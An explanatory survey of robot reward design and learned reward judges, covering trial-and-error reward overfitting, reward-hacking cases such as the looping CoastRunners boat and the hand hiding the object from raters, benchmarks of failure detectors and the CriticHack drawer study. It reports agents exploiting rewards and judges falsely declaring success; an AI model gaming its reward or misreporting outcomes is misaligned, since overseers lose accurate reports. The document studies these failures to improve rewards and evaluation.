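Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) tested for this kind of overfitting in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*. Their test world is a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and its true score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it isn't hungry. A reward function for this world consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

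They trained agents with 5,196 of these reward functions and ranked the functions by the agents' true scores. Then they repeated this with the discount factor lowered from 0.99 to 0.8. The two rankings were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.07, where 1 means the same order. Changing the learning algorithm could matter just as much. One reward function led to a total true score of 232,055 over a training run with one algorithm and 107 with another.

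Booth and colleagues also gave 30 people trained in reinforcement learning, most of them graduate students, an hour to design a reward for the same world. The available algorithms could learn from the true score alone, yet 97% of the participants added hints. Of all participants, 53% submitted a reward that failed to encode the task. When the food and water were in opposite corners, the best policy under that reward did worse than the best policy under the true score. Of the 22 participants whose rewards could be tested for overfitting, 15 had tried and abandoned a reward that did much better with at least one standard algorithm than the one they submitted.

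Most participants had ranked the four situations from best to worst and given each a number. One gave 1 point for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for being thirsty but not hungry, and −1 for being both. These points add up over time. An agent that stands at the water and keeps drinking collects 0.3 on every step, and it never earns more by going to look for food. The participant had made the same mistake as the designer of the circling mug robot. The study covers only one toy world, and designers on real projects have more than an hour, but they also have to set many more than four numbers.

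### The boat and the fist

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a well-known loophole, found while researchers were training an agent to play the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. Most people would say the aim is to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats. But the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and doesn't directly reward progress round the course. The researchers assumed the score would reflect how well the agent raced.

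The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. It still scored 20% higher on average than human players, and higher than anyone could by completing the course normally.

The targets worked as hints that gave reward repeatedly for reaching the same place, like the metres gained by the circling robot. Dharna and colleagues point out that examining the reward alone would not have revealed the problem, because the loophole also needed a lagoon and targets that reappear. They describe a similar case from the strategy game StarCraft II. Researchers rewarded agents for damaging enemy units, some of which had shields that recovered over time. The agents learned to leave those units alive, let their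 shields recover and then damage them again.

Stanford University's *Stanford Researchers Teach Robots What Humans Want* (2019) includes a different kind of loophole. A researcher named Biyik describes programming a robot arm to grasp a cylinder and hold it in the air. The code required the hand to be closed, the cylinder to be above a certain height, and the hand to be at the same height as the cylinder. The robot met these conditions by rolling the cylinder to the edge of the table, hitting it upward and making a fist next to it in the air.

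The robot briefly met all the conditions, but none of them required the cylinder to be inside the hand. A potential-based bonus would not have helped, because the definition of success was faulty. With the boat, the designers knew what success was but rewarded something else. Adding a condition about contact between the fingers and the cylinder would probably have closed this loophole, but someone had to see the fist to know that the condition was needed.

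People call such behaviour reward hacking. Knox and colleagues object that the term unfairly blames the agent for correctly optimising a flawed formula. To confirm a suspected loophole, they suggest comparing the behaviour's score with the score of the same behaviour without the undesirable part. If the original scores higher, the reward is probably at fault.

### Letting a language model write the reward

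Since 2023, researchers have used language models for much of this work. *Weights or Skills?* (2026), a survey of robot learning, treats a system called Eureka as the standard example. In Eureka, a language model receives the source code of a simulated environment and a task description, and writes a reward function as a program. Eureka trains policies with several candidate programs, gives the model a written summary of the training statistics, and has it write improved versions. The resulting rewards outperformed expert-written ones on 83% of 29 simulated tasks. A related system, Text2Reward, also takes feedback from people, and its rewards matched or beat expert-written ones on most of 17 tasks.

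Eureka also works by trial and error, but much faster. It has a safeguard that many human designers lacked, because it measures success separately from the hints. Park and colleagues describe the general arrangement as two nested loops, an inner loop that trains a policy on the shaped reward and an outer loop that scores that policy on the original task. A hint that sends the robot in circles would score low in the outer loop, and the search would drop it.

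This takes a lot of computing. According to *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026), each call to the language model in such systems leads to thousands of training updates. That paper's own method lets a model revise its code after a single trial, which takes much less computing but has lower peak performance on tasks that benefit from large-scale training. *MLREF* (2026) tries to reduce the computing needed by reusing modules when a language model designs rewards.

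Setting up a training task also involves more than writing the reward. When Park and colleagues had Eureka design only the reward for a simulated four-legged robot, its design scored 0.986, compared with 0.973 for the human design. When Eureka also had to choose what the robot senses, the score fell to 0.196. Those tests used GPT-4, and language models have since become much better at programming, so the drop may be smaller today.

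Eureka's outer loop needs a success measure that people have defined in advance. In *ROSETTA*, Srivastava, Wang and colleagues tried to do without one. A person watches a video of the robot and says in ordinary words what should change. A language model interprets the remark using images of the attempt and the person's earlier remarks. For example, if the person had already asked for a start further back, "No, get it to the center" becomes an instruction to push the ball to the centre of the target while still starting further back. The system then breaks the new goal into stages, and a second language model writes reward code for them. After training, the person picks the version they like best.

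Across 116 such requests in simulation, the trained policies succeeded 87% of the time on average, and people were more satisfied with the new behaviour after 86% of the requests. ROSETTA did better than Eureka and Text2Reward at requests that changed the task, but not at plain corrections. Srivastava and colleagues allowed each system only one round, although the two older systems were designed for several rounds. In a small test using a physical arm and coloured cubes, the policies succeeded 72.5% of the time after a first request and 80% after a second.

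The 87% depends on a success test contained in the generated code, so it doesn't necessarily show that the robot did what the person wanted. Sometimes the language model mostly ignored an unusually worded request and returned the old reward with few changes. The robot then scored well at something the person had not asked for. A person could also prefer a policy that scored badly. One person wanted the robot to push a ball along the table to a spot next to a bin, rather than pick it up. They preferred a policy that pushed the ball gently but never got it there, for a success rate of zero, over policies that picked the ball up and put it in the right place. People chose the policy with the highest success rate only 66% of the time.

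Mistakes can also carry over from one version of the code to the next. In one case, the code set the target position ten centimetres above an apple the robot was supposed to pick up. The robot completed the task anyway, partly by luck. The next version kept the error, and the robot repeatedly reached for the apple without lowering its gripper far enough.

So language models can write the hints and do much of the tuning, which used to take up much of a designer's time. Someone still has to decide what counts as success and notice when the robot passes the test without doing the job. The code can also use only the quantities available to the program. For the physical test, Srivastava and colleagues needed separate software to estimate each cube's position from a camera image, because only the simulation provided those positions directly. A language model can't write a penalty for coffee on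 the floor if no variable records that it is there.

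## How well can a learned model tell whether a robot has failed?

A kitchen camera records spilt coffee as a patch of brown pixels, and nobody can write a short formula that detects spills in such images. A model can learn to detect them from examples. Developers therefore increasingly use reward models, which take the instruction and a video of the robot's attempt and return a verdict or a score.

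With a trained judge, developers also don't have to write a new reward formula for every task. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 114 reward models, describes a typical hand-written reward for putting a bowl on a plate. It measures the remaining distance and checks whether the bowl rests on the plate with the gripper open. That formula can't score wiping a table, so a robot that accepts any instruction would need a new formula for each task. People could judge the attempts instead, but a single experiment can produce hundreds or thousands of them (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026, *FailBench*). Developers typically treat the judge's output as correct, whether they use it as a reward in training, to choose recordings worth learning from, to compare policies, or to decide whether the robot should try again.

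### Four questions about one attempt

Suppose the mug robot puts the coffee in front of Anna, then knocks the mug over with its arm as it withdraws, without breaking it. The task was complete until the mug fell. This outcome is worse than a clean delivery but better than breaking the mug in the doorway. Whether Anna will still get her coffee depends on whether this particular robot can pick up the mug and fetch more.

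A judge may be used to answer any of these questions, and a score of 0.8 means something different for each one. Liang, Lin and colleagues sort reward models by which question their output answers.

| Question | Typical output | Where training labels come from |
|---|---|---|
| Is it done? | Yes or no, or a grade | Recorded outcomes of past attempts |
| How far along is it? | A number from 0 to 1 | The position of a frame in a successful video |
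| Which attempt is better? | A choice between two | Human comparisons, or a success paired with a failure |
| What can still be achieved? | Expected future reward, or time left | What happened later under a particular policy |

Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reward Models*, built separate judges for the first three questions from the same vision-language model. They based the labels on when each frame occurred in its video. They sampled eleven evenly spaced frames from each video of a successful attempt and labelled them 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. For the comparison judge, they labelled the later of two frames as closer to the goal.

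This needs no human labelling, but the label measures time rather than achievement, and the progress scores were rough. On frames from videos kept out of training, the mean error was 0.302, down from 0.378 before training. If the test frames were spread evenly over the eleven labels, a program that always returned 0.5 would have done better, with an error of about 0.27. Simulated robots rewarded with these scores still did better than those trained by imitation learning alone.

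### Making failures out of successes

Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, trained a model to grade a whole attempt from 1 to 5. A 1 means no relevant change, a 3 means good progress with a major requirement unmet, and a 5 means the robot met every requirement. They chose five grades because simulated robots learned much more slowly from a trained model's yes-or-no verdicts than from a trained model's progress scores.

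Their main source was Open X-Embodiment, a collection of about a million robot demonstrations, all of which they treated as successes. A judge trained only on those could give everything a 5, so they made failures out of the successes. For some, they changed the instruction. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot earns a 1 if the instruction is to clean the pot. For others, they cut the video short. Another model checked that each new grade fitted. They also added natural failures from RoboArena, a project in which people at several laboratories run robot policies and score the results.

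The larger of their two judges was off by an average of 0.665 grades on 2,831 test videos that a person had checked. Qwen3-VL, the general model they started from, was off by 0.892, and the best of the other models, GPT-5 mini, by 0.691. They also used the judge to train a real robot arm. The arm's success rate rose from 5% to 50% at moving a toy monkey onto a towel and from 10% to 80% at opening a drawer. When a person gave the rewards instead, the success rates reached 75% and 90%, respectively.

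The arm trained with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google robotics model, did worse, reaching 10% and 45%. The model gave a 5 to an attempt in which the gripper missed the drawer handle and the drawer stayed shut. When prompted to describe the same video, it described the fingers closing around the handle and pulling the box along. It gave a 2 to another attempt, in which the drawer opened.

In *ROBOMETER*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained a model using real failures that nobody had scored. Elapsed time gives a rough measure of progress in a successful demonstration (about 0.5 at the halfway point), but not in a failed attempt, where the robot may get close, drop the object and start again. They therefore paired each failed attempt with a successful one at the same task and trained the model to pick the success. They made other pairs from attempts at different tasks, or by playing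 part of a successful video backwards to imitate lost progress.

Robometer predicts progress at each moment, whether the task is done, and which of two videos is better. Its training data covers more than a million attempts by 21 kinds of robot, including many failures. During training it received eight frames from each video, regardless of the video's length, so that it couldn't use length to judge quality. In one test video, a robot carries a marker to a pen holder and drops it. Robometer's progress score fell sharply at the drop, while RoboReward's stayed high.

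### FailBench: what a score of 0.77 means

Ordinary accuracy is misleading when one outcome is much more common than the other. If the mug robot delivers 90 mugs out of 100 and drops ten, a judge that passes every attempt is 90% accurate and catches nothing. Balanced accuracy gives the two outcomes equal weight:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of successes judged correctly + share of failures judged correctly)

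The judge that passes everything gets ½ × (1 + 0) = 0.5, the same as tossing a coin. A judge that recognises 72 of the 90 successes and 8 of the 10 failures gets 0.8. Its ordinary accuracy is 80%, lower than the first judge's 90%, but it is far more useful because it detects most of the failures.

RoboFAC-7B, a model trained to detect robot failures, had a reported accuracy of 80.6% on a test in which 79.7% of the attempts were failures. A model that called every attempt a failure would have scored almost as well. When Navasardyan and colleagues ran RoboFAC-7B on 30 failures and 30 successes, it classified all 30 failures correctly but also classified 28 of the successes as failures, for a balanced accuracy of 0.53.

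FailBench contains 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources, 12 with real robots and two simulated. About three-quarters of the failures happened without anyone staging or editing them. Navasardyan and colleagues kept each source's labels, inspected about a quarter of the examples by hand, and replaced those that looked wrong or ambiguous. They tested 13 detectors: six general models, two trained for robot work and five built specifically to detect failure.

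Gemini 3 Flash, a general model from Google, did best, with a balanced accuracy of 0.77. The open model Gemma-4-31B came next with 0.75, and the best specialist, Guardian, reached 0.63. Results varied widely between sources. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.90 on one set of staged failures and 0.60 on recordings of people assembling small parts by remote control. No detector scored higher on those recordings, and the average was 0.52.

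Assembly is probably hard because the outcome depends on contact. A peg that is fully inserted looks almost the same as one that has stopped just short, and the difference may be only a few dozen pixels. Navasardyan and colleagues read through some of the errors, without counting cases systematically, and found that detectors mostly detected when a robot handled the wrong object but missed grippers that had closed on nothing. Some of the sources also recorded force or sound, which might show whether there was contact, but FailBench supplies only images and the instruction.

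They also found a tendency to declare success, mainly by reading Gemma's written reasoning. In one video, a robot drops an apple on the way to a bowl, and the bowl is empty in every later frame, but Gemma's reasoning describes the apple as clearly visible in the bowl. In another, grapes seem to be in the gripper from one camera but are still on the table in two other views, and Gemma classed the attempt as a success. Gemini fits the same pattern, as it caught 12 of 30 staged kitchen failures in one run and 17 in another. But RoboFAC-7B and another specialist, ViFailback-8B, class almost everything as failure.

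More reasoning did not seem to help. Gemma's reasoning averaged 1,868 characters when its answer was wrong and 1,464 when it was right. A majority vote of the three best detectors gained about two points. Cropping the picture helped by a similar amount. A model picked out the part that would settle the outcome, and Gemini judged only that part. This corrected 223 of Gemini's verdicts and made 160 correct ones wrong, raising its balanced accuracy from 0.773 to 0.797.

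A judge that scores 0.77 gives the least reliable rewards when the robot rarely succeeds, which is also when the robot has most to learn from them. Suppose the judge is right about 77% of successes and 77% of failures, and a robot at the start of training succeeds 5% of the time, like the arm with the toy monkey. In 1,000 attempts, the judge rewards about 39 of the 50 successes and 219 of the 950 failures, so about 85% of the attempts it rewards are failures. Once the robot succeeds 90% of the time, about 97% of the attempts the same judge rewards are successes.

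### RRM-Bench-1K: lost progress and hidden views

In FailBench, a model gives one verdict at the end of an attempt, and the general models tested are no longer the newest. Liang, Lin and colleagues tested more recent models, including on judgements made during an attempt. Their benchmark, RRM-Bench-1K, has 1,117 videos of real robots attempting 52 tasks under learned policies. Annotators marked, frame by frame, when the robot met a condition of the task and when that condition stopped holding, so the correct score falls if, for example, a mug tips over.

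In a successful attempt, the robot moves purposefully, time passes, and the task gets done. A model judging the attempt could track any one of these and appear competent. Liang, Lin and colleagues therefore picked cases where the three don't all occur together, such as a robot wiping a table with an empty gripper, putting an object in the wrong place, or undoing what it has just achieved.

The 27 judges were fairly good at ranking finished attempts. Three of them, including OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, gave the highest final score to the most complete attempt at a task at least three-quarters of the time, compared with less than half for a random choice. Full successes were about twice as common as usual among the 10% of attempts that Robometer or RoboReward scored highest.

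The judges were much worse at detecting lost progress. The table shows, for some of them, the share of real drops in progress that they detected and the share of their reported drops that were real.

| Judge | Real falls detected | Reported falls that were real |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol, whole video in order | 24% | 74% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, two moments at a time | 36% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, whole video in order | 24% | 70% |
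| Robometer (4B) | 26% | 18% |
| RoboReward (4B) | 4% | 21% |
| Robo-Dopamine 2.0 (4B), several cameras | 57% | 22% |

RoboReward's poor result comes partly from its design. Lee and colleagues built it to grade complete attempts, and its five grades are too coarse to register most changes. The two rows for GPT-6.1 Sol show that results also depend heavily on the query. When the model compares two moments at a time, it detects more falls but also reports many false ones.

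General models detected drops fairly often but hardly reacted when a robot put something in the wrong place. Unlike a drop, a wrong placement looks like progress to any judge that doesn't check it against the instruction. In one video, a robot knocks over the shelf while putting books back. Liang, Lin and colleagues plotted nine judges' scores for this video. Five lowered the score when the shelf fell, and two ended with a higher score than before the fall.

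A popular measure of reward models doesn't reveal this weakness. It measures how closely a judge's scores follow elapsed time in videos of successful attempts. A clock gets a perfect 1.0 without any information from the video, which is higher than any of the judges. RoboReward gets 0.81, although it misses 96% of the falls.

The sensing gap also affects learned judges, since they depend on what the cameras show. In RRM-Bench-1K, more than a third of the single camera views show too little, or only part, of what is needed to judge the task. If the robot's arm hides the mug, a judge should answer that it can't tell, but none of the 27 judges had an output for that. When no view showed the task, most of the judges that compared two moments still reported progress. Scores from the models that took the whole video in order stayed almost constant, which seems more sensible, though the test marked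 it as an error. Additional cameras helped the judges that could take each view as a separate input.

Liang, Lin and colleagues conclude that the best judges are good enough to choose between recordings, but should not be used to reward a robot at every moment of its training because that would encourage reward hacking. They cite CriticHack, a 2026 test in which training against a fixed judge could increase both task success and wrong-object failures.

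### Agreement with people on harder tasks

A robot can finish its task and still do it badly, so *Good Embodied Reward Models Need Bad Behavior Data* (Tian, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) compared judges with human preferences. It used RoboArena videos in which several policies tried the same task and a person scored each attempt from 0 to 100. For every pair of attempts with different scores, it checked whether a judge ranked them in the same order as the person did. Random guessing would agree with the person half the time.

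The three judges were ReWiND, which learns from successful videos and altered copies of them; Dopamine, an earlier version of the Robo-Dopamine judge in the table; and GVL, which prompts a general model, here GPT-5. Their judgments matched people's on 72% to 77% of pairs for picking up and placing objects. Agreement fell to the low or mid-60s for pouring and for turning objects around, and was 52% to 62% for using tools, such as wiping a whiteboard.

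In one of Tian and colleagues' own videos, a two-armed robot has to lift a lid and put it on the table without touching a bowl. The lid hits the bowl, but all three judges give high scores. In another, a robot pours nuts onto a plate and some land beside it, while the scores from GVL and ReWiND keep rising. The method may explain part of the judges' disagreement with people. Tian and colleagues added up each judge's scores over the whole video, so an attempt that goes well for a long time and fails at the end keeps most of its points.

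They attribute the excessive optimism to a shortage of failures in the training data. Failures are expensive to collect on a physical robot and can be dangerous. Researchers often discard the ones that do happen, because imitation learning needs good examples to copy. In RH20T, a large collection of remotely controlled robot tasks and one of FailBench's sources, 838 of the 12,625 usable recordings were failures. Larger collections of failures are beginning to appear, including RoboMIND, which has about 5,000 real failures labelled by cause.

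Artificial failures only partly fill the gap. Liang, Lin and colleagues point out that each way of making them teaches a particular distinction. Reversed video teaches a model that backward motion is bad, but real failures, such as dropping a mug, happen forwards in time. Changing the instruction teaches it to notice when a robot does the wrong task, which is different from noticing when the robot does the right task but puts the mug down in the wrong place.

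Tian and colleagues considered the objection that the judges go wrong because they lack information, since they can't touch or hear. They reply that people judged the same attempts without readings from force or touch sensors. That answer is fair for spilt nuts but weaker for assembly. The RoboArena evaluators were also running the trials, so they may have seen things that the cameras missed.

### Does training on failures help?

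To test their explanation, Tian and colleagues added examples of failure to GVL's prompt without retraining the model. Written descriptions of common failures made little difference on their own, but adding videos of real failures improved agreement with people by about 8% on simple tasks such as picking and pushing. On pouring and tool use, agreement improved only when the researchers also supplied a score for each moment of the failed video, and then by about 10%. GVL generated ten sets of these scores for a pair of attempts, and the researchers kept a set that ranked the pair as a person had.

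Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues trained versions of Robometer on different data and measured how well each ranked failed, mediocre and successful attempts in new scenes. Their measure, Kendall's tau, is 1 when every pair is in the right order and 0 when right and wrong orders are equally common. A version trained only to predict progress scored 0.31. Adding comparisons between videos, but no real failures, raised the score to 0.54, and adding real failures raised it to 0.64. Without ties, those scores would correspond to about 66%, 77% and 82% of pairs in the right order. The clock-like measure of progress stayed between 0.93 and 0.95 throughout.

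FailBench seems to suggest the opposite. Its five specialists were general models that their developers had trained further to judge robot failures. Navasardyan and colleagues ran the original models on the same attempts, and every specialist did worse than the model it was trained from.

| Specialist | Balanced accuracy | Original general model |
|---|---|---|
| Guardian | 0.627 | 0.629 |
| RoboReward (8B) | 0.619 | 0.675 |
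| ViFailback | 0.587 | 0.675 |
| RoboFAC | 0.514 | 0.555 |
| FailSense | 0.503 | 0.506 |

Two of these differences are negligible, and FailSense's original model already performed at chance level. But Guardian matched its original model only because FailBench includes two sets of recordings from Guardian's developers. Without those sets, Guardian scored 0.596 and its original model scored 0.639.

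The likeliest explanation is that the specialists learned to recognise particular kinds of failure. Lee and colleagues report a comparison that supports this. When they trained the smaller RoboReward model without artificial failures, its average error on their whole test rose from 0.845 to 1.450 grades. Most of that test consists of artificial failures and ordinary successes. On the natural attempts from RoboArena, the error was 0.797 without the artificial failures and 0.806 with them, so they had made no real difference there. (RoboReward can beat its original on grades and lose to it on FailBench partly because the two tests count different things. A grade of 4 for a perfect attempt is a small error on one and may be a wrong verdict on the other.)

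A result from Robometer also suggests that variety in the training data matters. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues trained the general model behind Robometer on the RoboFAC collection alone, which has about 11,000 attempts. Its ranking score on RoboFAC's attempts was 0.10. Robometer scored 0.44 on them without training on RoboFAC, and 0.80 after training on it.

Another possible explanation is that retraining on a narrow task damages abilities the general model already had. The evidence so far doesn't rule this out, because Tian and colleagues put their examples in the prompt instead of retraining the model, and the Robometer comparison involves only retrained versions. FailBench did not include Robometer, so nobody has shown that a model trained broadly on natural failures does better on FailBench than the original model.

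An experiment could distinguish between the two explanations. Researchers would retrain three copies of a general model on equal amounts of data, one on artificial failures, one on natural failures from a single laboratory, and one on natural failures from many laboratories. They would also give the original model some of the same failures in its prompt. All the versions would then judge attempts from laboratories that contributed no training data. If only the copy trained on natural failures from many laboratories beat the original, the main problem would be a shortage of such data. If every retrained copy did worse than the original and the prompted model did better, developers would be better off leaving the general model unchanged and collecting failures to include in its prompt.

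## What happens when a robot is trained to please a learned judge?

A reward model's test accuracy applies only to the attempts in the test. Training then shifts the robot towards attempts that score higher, which include attempts the reward model overrates as well as good ones.

Suppose the mug robot's judge makes only one kind of mistake: it approves deliveries to the wrong person. If those make up 1% of the recorded attempts, the judge is 99% accurate on them. But a robot that gives Anna's coffee to Ben gets the full reward, so training does nothing to discourage it. If training causes a distribution shift in which half of the robot's deliveries go to the wrong person, the same judge is right about only half of them.

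### Two early cases

The judge can also be a person. In OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), people watched pairs of short clips and picked the one closer to the goal. A reward model learned to predict their choices, and its scores trained the policy. About 900 choices, less than an hour of one person's time, were enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. But in a grasping task, the simulated hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to hold the object. Dharna and colleagues note that the raters saw the scene from a single viewpoint. OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the picture, which helped the raters judge depth.

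*End-to-end deep reinforcement learning without reward engineering* (Singh, 2019) describes a robot arm that had to push a green object onto a red marker. Its reward was the success probability from a classifier, a model trained to tell pictures of success from pictures of failure. The arm learned to move in a peculiar way that raised this probability to 1.0 without solving the task. The classifier's training pictures included no failures of that kind. Ruling out such loopholes in advance would have required training pictures that covered every situation the robot could get into.

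Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018) avoid this in *Variational Inverse Control with Events* by retraining the classifier along with the policy. The user supplies only examples of success. They train the policy to score highly on the current classifier, then train the classifier to distinguish the user's examples from the robot's latest attempts, and repeat. A trick that earns a high score in one round becomes an example of failure in the next. Training ends when the classifier can no longer distinguish the robot's results from the user's.

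This method needed thousands of pictures of success. Singh describes a later version that started with about 80 and had a person label another 25 to 75 images during training. A real robot using it learned to push a mug onto a coaster in slightly over an hour.

Developers may prefer to leave a large, general reward model unchanged while the policy trains. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a policy was trained on a nut-assembly task using only rewards from a general vision-language model. The predicted reward rose during training, but the policy never completed the task. Anyone measuring real success would have noticed this failure, but such failures are harder to notice when real success also rises.

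### Opening the wrong drawer

In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied a simulated robot arm instructed to "open the middle drawer". An attempt succeeded if the middle drawer ended at least 54 mm open. The drawer above it was already partly open. A failed attempt counted as a wrong-drawer failure if the robot pulled that upper drawer more than 20 mm further out.

The robot started with a policy trained on demonstrations. In each training run, it made 5,040 practice attempts and received a reward at the end of each one. In some runs, the reward was Robometer's estimate of the probability of success, based on eight video frames. In others, it was a score from RoboReward. In the control runs, it was the simulator's measurement of how far the middle drawer had opened, up to the required 54 mm. The simulator also supplied the true outcomes for the final test, and the two judges never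 received those outcomes.

| Reward used in training | Change in success | Change in wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 points | +10.9 points |
| RoboReward | +5.9 points | +11.6 points |
| True completion | +13.9 points | +1.6 points |

Before this training, 17.2% of attempts succeeded and 14.1% opened the wrong drawer. Both rates rose in all five Robometer runs and all three RoboReward runs. The small rise in wrong-drawer failures after training on true completion was within the margin of error. Because the starting policy, task and training algorithm were the same, the difference must come from the reward. The effect remained when Luo and colleagues changed the 20 mm threshold to values from 5 to 40 mm.

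The policies then ran on a physical arm in front of a matching cabinet, without further training. In 120 trials, the starting policy opened the wrong drawer 8.3% of the time and succeeded 10.8% of the time. After Robometer training, wrong-drawer failures rose to 24.2% and successes to 17.5%, so the robot opened the wrong drawer more often than the right one. The policies trained on true completion opened the wrong drawer in 10.0% of trials and succeeded in 20.0%. The 95% interval for the gap in wrong-drawer failures between the two rewards is wide, about 4 to 25 percentage points, but excludes zero.

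### Why both usual checks passed

Robometer passed two checks that a developer would normally run. It scored successes above failures, and the robot succeeded more often as training went on.

The usual measure for the first check is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that the judge scores a randomly chosen success higher than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. A perfect judge gets 1, and random guessing gets 0.5. Robometer's AUROC was 0.850 on 512 attempts by the starting policy.

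That figure combines two very different results. Of the 424 failures, 352 were attempts in which the robot opened neither drawer far enough to count, and Robometer scored successes above these 91.4% of the time. The other 72 were wrong-drawer failures, for which its AUROC was only 0.539. Weighting each result by its share of the failures gives the overall figure:

(72/424) × 0.539 + (352/424) × 0.914 ≈ 0.850

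Robometer could therefore look accurate overall while hardly distinguishing the right drawer from the wrong one. A second drawer study started from a policy already trained against learned judges. In that study, Robometer scored wrong-drawer failures above successes more often than not, with an AUROC of 0.372 for separating the two, but its overall AUROC was still 0.813.

To find out what Robometer's scores depended on, Luo and colleagues rescored the same videos with different instructions. With "pick up the cup", the average scores fell to almost zero. With "open the top drawer", attempts that had opened the middle drawer still scored higher. So the scores reflected the kind of task but not which drawer the instruction named.

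Robometer's training included videos paired with the wrong instruction, and Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues set the correct progress score for these at zero. But if most of the wrong instructions named a different kind of action, the model could have learned to reject them without checking which object the robot handled. Luo and colleagues recommend adding examples in which a robot performs the right action on another object in the same scene.

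### Which outcomes training makes more common

The second check passed because training turned some ordinary failures into successes and others into wrong-drawer failures. A short formula shows how this can happen.

Training methods often limit how far a policy can move from its starting behaviour. One way to write this is to maximise

average score − β × (distance from the starting policy)

The distance here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The number β sets the price of changing. When β is large, the policy stays close to where it began, and when β is small, training pursues the score harder. The best policy under this objective satisfies

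new share ∝ old share × exp(score / β)

where the share is how often an outcome happens, and the sign ∝ means that the results still have to be scaled to add up to 100%.

Suppose the outcomes are 17% successes, 14% wrong-drawer failures and 69% other failures, which is close to the starting policy's shares. Suppose also that the judge scores these outcomes 0.6, 0.55 and 0.2, and that β is 0.5.

| Outcome | Old share | exp(score / 0.5) | Product | New share |
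|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right drawer | 17% | 3.32 | 0.564 | 28% |
| Wrong drawer | 14% | 3.00 | 0.421 | 21% |
| Other failure | 69% | 1.49 | 1.029 | 51% |

Wrong-drawer failures rise by half even though the judge scores the right drawer highest. This happens because they mostly replace ordinary failures, which get lower scores. When training changes the policy only slightly, an outcome becomes more common if its average score is above the average for all attempts, which is about 0.32 here.

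Stronger training does not necessarily help. With β at 0.1, the shares become 64%, 32% and 5%. The difference between 0.6 and 0.55 starts to matter only when training is much stronger. With β at 0.02, the wrong-drawer share falls to about 6%, but this assumes that every success scores 0.6 and every wrong-drawer failure scores 0.55. Real scores vary within each group, and strong training favours the highest-scoring attempts. In the second drawer study, 13 of the 16 attempts that Robometer scored highest were wrong-drawer failures.

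Luo and colleagues saw the result of this in a simpler form of training that could only choose among 24 fixed patterns of random noise to feed the policy. In one run, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 to 54 out of 64 attempts. Successes fell from 12 to 4, so measuring success would have revealed the problem.

They also tested the formula on the main experiment by reweighting the starting policy's 512 attempts according to their Robometer scores. They chose β so that the average score rose as much as it had in training. The formula predicted increases of 9.7 points in success and 7.2 points in wrong-drawer failures, while the actual increases averaged 10.0 and 10.2 points over eight training runs. The match is rough partly because training can produce new behaviour, while the formula can only make existing behaviour more or less common.

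### A prediction made before training

Explaining a result afterwards is easier than predicting it, so Luo and colleagues also made predictions for a new task. The robot had to place a bright red cube on a wooden block. A decoy sat next to the red cube, and in most tests the decoy was a cube of almost the same red.

The starting policy mostly picked a cube by its position, regardless of its colour. Moving towards one position meant moving away from the other, so stacking the decoy replaced stacking the right cube. The difference between the scores for those two outcomes was therefore what mattered, and the low scores for failing to stack anything no longer did.

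Robometer gave higher scores to stacks when the cube came from the second position, whichever of the two reds it was. The formula therefore predicted that training would increase wrong-cube stacks if the decoy was in the second position, but not if the cubes were swapped. In a third version, the correct cube was in the first position and the decoy was sometimes near-red and sometimes blue. Robometer scored stacks of the blue decoy low enough that the first position had the higher average score, so the formula predicted no increase.

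All three predictions held. Wrong-cube stacks rose from 20% to 69% of attempts when the near-red decoy was in the second position. In the other two versions, they fell from 18% to zero, and success reached 88% and 84%. A developer who tested only one of those two versions would have concluded that Robometer was a good reward for this task.

Developers can use the same reasoning to run a check before training. They run the starting policy, label its successes and wrong-object failures, and score every attempt with the judge. If the wrong-object failures score higher on average than the attempts they could replace, training will probably make those failures more common. The check was right in all nine studies in which Luo and colleagues trained the full policy, including seven where they made the prediction beforehand. It used at most 512 attempts, about a tenth of the number in one training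 run, so people could label them by watching the videos.

Someone still has to think of the wrong outcome before labeling it, and the starting policy has to produce it at least occasionally. The check might have missed the block-pushing robot's trick, which may have appeared only during training.

### Repairing the judge

When the check predicts trouble, the developer has to change the reward, because gentler training only slows the increase. One repair changes the images that the judge receives. After each simulated attempt, the program returns every object that the instruction doesn't name to its starting position, renders the video frames again, and gives them to Robometer. In the new frames of a wrong-drawer failure, the arm has moved but the upper drawer is where it started.

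Before training, this repair reduced the average score for wrong-drawer failures from 0.61 to 0.19, and for successes only from 0.64 to 0.61. Training on the new scores raised success by 14.1 points and changed wrong-drawer failures by 1.9, about the same as training on true completion. The stacking version where wrong-cube stacks had reached 69% now had none, and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the physical arm, the repaired policies opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% for the ordinary Robometer policies.

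Luo and colleagues checked that the repair worked for the reason they gave. When they rendered the final scene again without moving anything back, wrong-object failures still increased. They also tried a simpler rule that gave no reward if any unnamed object had moved by more than a millimetre. In 85 of the starting policy's 88 successes, the robot had nudged another drawer at least that far. Training on this rule reduced the number of successes to 25.

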